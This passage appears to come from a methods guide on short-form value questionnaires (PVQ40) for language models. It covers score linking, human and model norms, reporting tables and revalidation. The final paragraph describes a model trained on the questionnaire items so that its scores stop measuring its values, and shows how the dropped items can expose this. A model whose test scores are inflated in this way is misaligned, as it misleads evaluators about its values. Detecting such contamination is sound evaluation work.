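Linking doesn't add information. Models that tie on the short form stay tied, and the top short score of 6 becomes 5.8, so no model can reach the long form's maximum. If the two forms correlate .86, the best guess of this model's long-form score is 5.23, below the linked score of 5.3, because part of its high short score is probably luck. Evaluators should therefore use linking to compare sets of scores and prediction to estimate one model's missing score. For centred profiles, they should link the raw scores first and then centre them again, weighting each value by its number of items in the long form.

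The link holds only for respondents like those whose answers were used to calculate it. Suppose people average 4.5 on the long scale with a standard deviation of .7, and 4.4 on the kept items with a standard deviation of .8. The link calculated from people converts the model's short-form score of 5.6 to 5.55 on the long scale, which is higher than about 93% of people if their scores are normally distributed. The link calculated from models gives 5.3, which is higher than about 87%. Human norms for the long form can't show which figure is right, because they contain no information about how models answer the kept items.

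Human norms are a doubtful standard for models, even on the long form. In data from Rozen and colleagues, people's average centred score for universalism (concern for others) is .50, while Gemini Pro's ranged from .74 to 1.68 across four combinations of prompt and temperature. A percentile would therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) found that personas played by a language model answered more predictably than the measurement model implies on six of the seven items in each subscale.

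Norms for models would need a representative sample of models, and *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) points out that nobody has defined one. Repeated runs of a single model can't replace such a sample. In that paper, GPT-4 took a 60-item personality test 100 times and gave the same answer every time on 18 of the items. Saying that a model scores above the average of 25 named models is safer than giving it a percentile.

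### What to report

Sibley and colleagues are unusually open about how they chose most of their short scales. They used factor loadings from unpublished pilot data, published statistics where available, focus groups and personal opinion, and they call the process somewhat unsystematic. Readers can then judge how far to discount the results, which they can't do when a paper lists only the final items and an alpha. The table uses invented entries to show what a report on a 20-item form for language models should contain.

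| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Items and scoring key | Two PVQ40 items per value, listed by number; 6 means "very much like me"; scores centred on the mean of all 20 items |
| Selection data | 24 models from eight developers, with exact versions and dates |
| Objective | Smallest average difference from the centred long scores |
| Number of forms searched | All 59,049 that experts had approved, with one objective and one scoring rule |
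| Held-out results | Average difference of .28 points in new families (95% interval .21 to .37), against .36 for random forms |
| Prompt variants | Both option orders and four introductions, one of them held out |
| Refusals | 2% of calls, mostly on power items; no score for a value with a missing item |
| Intended use | Ranking English-language assistants without personas; not for predicting behaviour or comparing models with people |

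The number of forms searched should include abandoned attempts. An evaluator who tried five objectives and reports the best one has searched five times as many combinations as the table shows.

Held-out tests also have to measure what the short form will be used for. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) tested subsets drawn from about 520 tasks for one changing AI agent. With 50 tasks, a weighted selection estimated the pass rate slightly better than random tasks did (an error of 4.2 points against 4.6), but ranked the agent's runs slightly worse (.61 against .64). With 100 tasks, it ranked them clearly better (.89 against .77). The pass-rate error alone could have misled someone who wanted to rank versions.

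### When to validate again

When a new model family appears, the evaluator can run a small check by giving the family's first model both the short and long forms. If the difference between the two scores is much larger than in the held-out families, the short form needs to be validated again and may need new items. After that, giving the long form to, say, every fifth model adds little work and can reveal a gradual change in the difference.

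A new language requires new validation, even with an authorised translation. A translated item can be milder or more demanding than the original, which changes both the short scores and their link to the long form. The evaluator should give both forms in the new language to the same models and calculate a new link.

A form also needs to be validated again when most models score near one end of a scale, for example when more than half are within half a point of the maximum. The scale then needs more demanding items. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) handles this by keeping a fixed set of anchor items and generating new items only when a model falls outside the range the anchors cover. It then places the new items on the same scale as the anchors.

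Value questionnaires also need anchors because, as *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains, the same score on different sets of items represents different levels. If a more demanding benevolence item lowers every model's score by half a point, a new model that scores 4.8 may be equal to an older one that scored 5.3 on the previous version. Several older models should therefore answer both versions, preferably before their developers withdraw them.

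If a developer trains a model on the items, the model's scores may no longer measure its values, and linking can't correct them. The items left out of the short form can help detect this. Suppose the kept and dropped benevolence items both averaged 5.0 before training, and afterwards the kept ones average 5.8 and the dropped ones 5.1. The model has probably learned the answers to particular items. If both averages rise to 5.8, the training may have had a more general effect, or it may have included the whole long form. The evaluator then needs new, unpublished items or behavioural tasks to tell which.
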